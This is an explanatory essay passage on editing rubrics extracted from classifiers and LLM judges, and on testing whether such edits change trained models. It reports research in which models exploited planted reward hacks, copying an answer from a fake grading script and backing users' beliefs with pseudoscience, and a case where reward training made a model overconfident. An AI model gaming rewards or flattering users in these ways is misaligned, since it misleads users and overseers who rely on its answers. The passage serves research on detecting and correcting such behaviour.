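Sanitisation sometimes removed the main description of a hack but left phrases that still caused it, so the model hacked less than before but didn't stop. In one hinted setting, the hint was a fake Python script that appeared to grade the model against a particular answer. A prompt that began "You are a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made the model copy that answer more often. In the sycophancy setting, an instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance" tended to make the model support users' beliefs with pseudoscience. Leftover examples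 of the hack had a similar effect.

The same could easily happen with a rubric. If an editor deletes "flag comments that mention a sexual orientation" but leaves "I am a gay man" among the examples of flagged comments, the judge may keep flagging such comments. Searching for related examples and hints after each deletion should catch many leftovers, and the count of intended changes shows whether any still affect the judge's decisions.

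The second failure concerned habits the model already had. In an early version of Word Chain, users asked the model to assess its phrases "with a ruthlessly critical eye", but it often left out the criticism even before any optimisation. GEPA didn't need to add an instruction to leave it out, so someone reading the prompt wouldn't have known about the habit. Biddulph and Carroll fixed the task by asking for as many reasons as possible that each phrase might be invalid. Similarly, if a rubric never needed a line about threats, an editor has no line to delete and has to add one to change the model's default.

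Finally, in two of the three settings, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. Biddulph and Carroll think some strategies may be hard to express in language, though they expect better search methods to help. If a rubric likewise leaves out part of its classifier's behaviour, nobody can edit that part.

#### What carries over to a classifier

Biddulph and Carroll copied the behaviour that a reward encourages in a model, not a classifier's decisions. They had also planted the flaws themselves, so they knew what to look for and could measure the true reward. Someone editing a rubric for Perspective has neither advantage.

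The first two failures carry over directly, because a judge also relies partly on the text and partly on its own habits. The improvement carries over less well. Biddulph and Carroll gave the edited prompt to the model whose behaviour they wanted to change, so the edit took effect immediately. An edited rubric changes only the judge's verdicts. It doesn't affect a chatbot until someone trains it on those verdicts, and training may have other effects.

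### Whether an edit reaches a trained model

Sodhi and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how reliably people can improve a model's behaviour by editing unwanted preferences out of a rubric. They call for an end-to-end test in which someone edits a rubric, trains a model on the judge's verdicts, and checks whether the targeted behaviour changes without new problems appearing.

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) come fairly close to this in *From Constitutions to Control*, although they changed weights instead of wording. They didn't extract their rubric from a classifier either. They followed these steps with three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B:

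1. Claude Opus 4.7 turned Anthropic's published constitution for Claude into 329 criteria. Each covers one behaviour, so feedback that is too harsh and feedback that is too soft are separate criteria.
2. The researchers collected several answers to each question, chosen or written to differ in the relevant behaviours. The model they were going to train scored every answer on 89 of the criteria and ranked the answers by how well they fitted the constitution.
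3. A program fitted a weight to each criterion, so that the weighted sum r predicted the rankings. The predicted probability of choosing an answer is e^r divided by the sum of e^r for all the answers still in the ranking. For two answers this is σ(r₁ − r₂), as in an ordinary reward model.
4. The researchers changed selected weights, took the highest-scoring answer to each question, and fine-tuned the model on those answers.

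The scores from the second step don't depend on the weights, so the researchers could reuse them for every edit.

Sycophancy needed special treatment, because praise may be sincere. The grader therefore gets a fresh reply to the same request without the user's opinion, and checks whether the opinion changed the model's assessment. The edited reward is

r − βs(g₁ + g₂)

where g₁ measures how far the answer moved towards what the user wanted to hear, g₂ how far it moved the other way, s is the standard deviation of the original reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without g₂, the models might have learned to contradict users for show.

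The changed weights mostly had the intended effects:

| Change to the weights | Intended effect | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| More reward for conservative arguments, less for liberal ones | All three models gave more conservative answers, including on topics left out of training | Harmfulness stayed fairly stable |
| More reward for helpfulness | All three gave more helpful answers | Answers also became more harmful, and some models became more liberal |
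| A penalty on sycophancy | Ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user liked it, including for a type of text left out of training | Some sensitivity to the user's opinion remained |

The rise in harmfulness is partly due to the choice of questions. Gaebler and colleagues chose requests where the more helpful answer was less safe, to study the trade-off. Rewarding helpfulness more might do little harm on ordinary questions. They also tested general knowledge and instruction-following on 200 questions each, and scores stayed broadly stable across weights. The standard error on each test is about 3 percentage points, so small losses wouldn't show.

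This is good evidence that changing an explicit weight can change a trained model's behaviour. It is weaker evidence about ARGO, because ARGO's best rubrics leave the weighing to the judge and so have no explicit weight on confident tone to reduce. Anyone who plans to edit a rubric would do better to have the judge score each criterion and a program combine the scores, even if this slightly reduces agreement.

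#### Biases the criteria cannot express

In another experiment, Gaebler and colleagues changed a growing share of the preference labels for job recommendations to favour the gender-stereotypical job. Models trained with ordinary reward models gave more stereotypical recommendations, but models trained with the rubric barely changed. The rubric has a criterion for treating people differently by gender but none for which gender benefits, so there was little room to learn the stereotype.

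The comparison wasn't quite even. In this round of training, the ordinary reward models learned only from 400 biased pairs, while the program fitted the rubric's weights to 200 of those pairs plus unbiased rankings from three other tasks. Some of the rubric's resistance may come from that mixture. The result is also a drawback for someone copying a classifier, because a rubric with no criterion for a bias can't reveal that bias in the classifier.

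#### Training can move the problem elsewhere

The training method in *From Constitutions to Control* selects from a fixed set of answers. Reinforcement learning lets the model write new ones, so the model can find ways to earn reward that nobody included in the test. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, 2026) describes such a case, in which a length penalty shortened a model's answers, as intended, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

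Lamparth also proves that tests on a fixed set of answers can't always detect this. A successful correction, one that goes too far, and one that shifts the problem to another feature can all produce identical scores on those answers, even if the tester knows the true reward of each. The differences appear only in the answers the model writes after training. Deleting the line about confident tone might similarly lead a model to earn reward through flattery or unnecessary detail, and the 1,000 fixed pairs wouldn't reveal it.

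*RARE* (2026) uses a design that suits the end-to-end test. It trained a model to write video scripts and, when the rubric was revised, continued training from the same checkpoint in two branches, one with the original rubric and one with the revised rubric. Both branches used the same data in the same order for 20 steps. The revised rubric led to better scripts for all three types of video. A researcher could test the edit about tone by training two branches in this way, then comparing fresh answers from each for confidence, accuracy, length and flattery. It would be worth training each branch several times, since two runs can differ by chance.

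### Choosing how to use the edited rubric

The simplest use of the rubric is to give it to auditors. The original rubric describes what the classifier does, while the edited one describes what somebody wants it to do, so auditors need both, clearly labelled. Publishing only the edited version would make the unchanged classifier look better than it is. Sodhi and colleagues suggest using a learned rubric to decide whether to collect new data, retrain the reward model or add another measure. None of these uses requires the judge to make decisions in the finished product.

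The other uses put the judge to work:

- As a second opinion, the judge checks some of the classifier's decisions and sends disagreements to a person.
- As a replacement, the judge makes every decision.
- As a source of labels, the judge classifies many cases once, and engineers train a new small classifier on the results.

#### Replacement changes more than the edit

Before an edited judge replaces a classifier, the important comparison is between the judge and the classifier. Suppose the original rubric matches a moderation filter on 880 of 1,000 comments, and an edit then changes the judge's verdict on 20 of those 880, all as intended. A comparison with the original rubric shows only those 20 changes. But replacing the filter with the judge changes 140 decisions, because the original rubric's verdicts already differed from the filter's on the other 120. Some of those 120 changes may be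 improvements, but the editor didn't choose them.

Asking the judge for a narrower second opinion avoids most of these changes. The filter still decides, but when it flags a comment, the judge answers one question, such as whether the comment merely mentions a sexual orientation and contains nothing objectionable. If so, the website publishes the comment. This should change roughly the 20 decisions and leave the 120 alone. It can only correct flags, because the judge never sees the comments the filter allows.

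Replacing the classifier makes more sense when it is being discontinued, as Perspective is, or when people want to see and control every criterion. A company training a chatbot can also replace its reward model with the judge. This is riskier because the chatbot may learn to exploit weaknesses in the judge as well as in the rubric.

#### Cost and speed

To illustrate the costs, suppose a website receives a million comments a day and its filter flags 10% of them. For each comment, the judge reads 700 tokens (short pieces of text), including the rubric, and writes 200 tokens of reasoning. At $0.30 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written, one verdict costs $0.00045.

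| Use | Judge calls | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Document for auditors | None after testing | Nothing further |
| Second opinion on all flagged comments and 1% of the others | 109,000 a day | $49 a day |
| Replacement | 1,000,000 a day | $450 a day |
| Labels for a small classifier | 100,000 once | $45, plus training |

Taking the majority of five verdicts multiplies these costs by five, and making a separate call for each criterion can raise them by a similar factor. The judge is also slower. A small classifier usually takes a few milliseconds per comment, whereas a judge that writes out its reasoning may take seconds. That delay may be too long for live chat but is rarely a problem when a person will review the comment anyway.

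#### Training a new small classifier

A small classifier can learn from the judge's verdicts, much as Zhou and colleagues train the small model in eXTC on reasoning based on their rulebook. The classifier runs quickly and takes little compute, but people can't interpret its weights. The edited rubric describes what the engineers tried to teach it, which may differ from what it learned. It therefore needs its own tests, including the pairs that differ in one feature.

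Criteria that rarely apply need extra examples. If one comment in a thousand neutrally mentions a sexual orientation, 100,000 random comments contain only about 100 such mentions, and the small classifier may not learn the exception.

Engineers could also limit unintended changes by using the old classifier's decisions as labels for most comments and the judge's verdicts only for those the edit is meant to affect. The new classifier would then learn the old behaviour with one correction, without also learning the judge's 120 unrelated disagreements. Mixing labels this way seems to be untested, and the new classifier might not learn exactly where the exception ends, but the method is easy to try.

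#### When the judge changes

Companies regularly update and retire their language models, and a rubric written for one judge may work differently with the next. Pu and colleagues gave the same unedited rubrics to three judges and measured exact agreement with human scores. On student essays, QwQ-32B reached 22.2%, GPT-5 mini 18.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 12.5%. On a set of short answers, GPT-5 mini reached 73.4%, QwQ 68.2% and Llama 55.4%. The best judge differed between the two tasks, so a newer model may agree less with human scores on some tasks than the one it replaces.

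Whoever runs the judge should keep the fixed cases and all the judge's verdicts on them. Before switching to a new judge, they should rerun the cases on it, making the same allowance for chance as after an edit. The cases should cover criteria the rubric omits, such as threats, because the new judge may have different defaults. They should also cover every past edit, because a new judge that scores confident answers higher by default could bring back a preference that an editor removed.

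An open-weight judge makes this easier, because its users can keep the same version for as long as they like. A small classifier trained on the old judge's verdicts also keeps working after the company retires the judge. But when the classifier's owners change the rubric and need new labels, they will have to test a new judge first.
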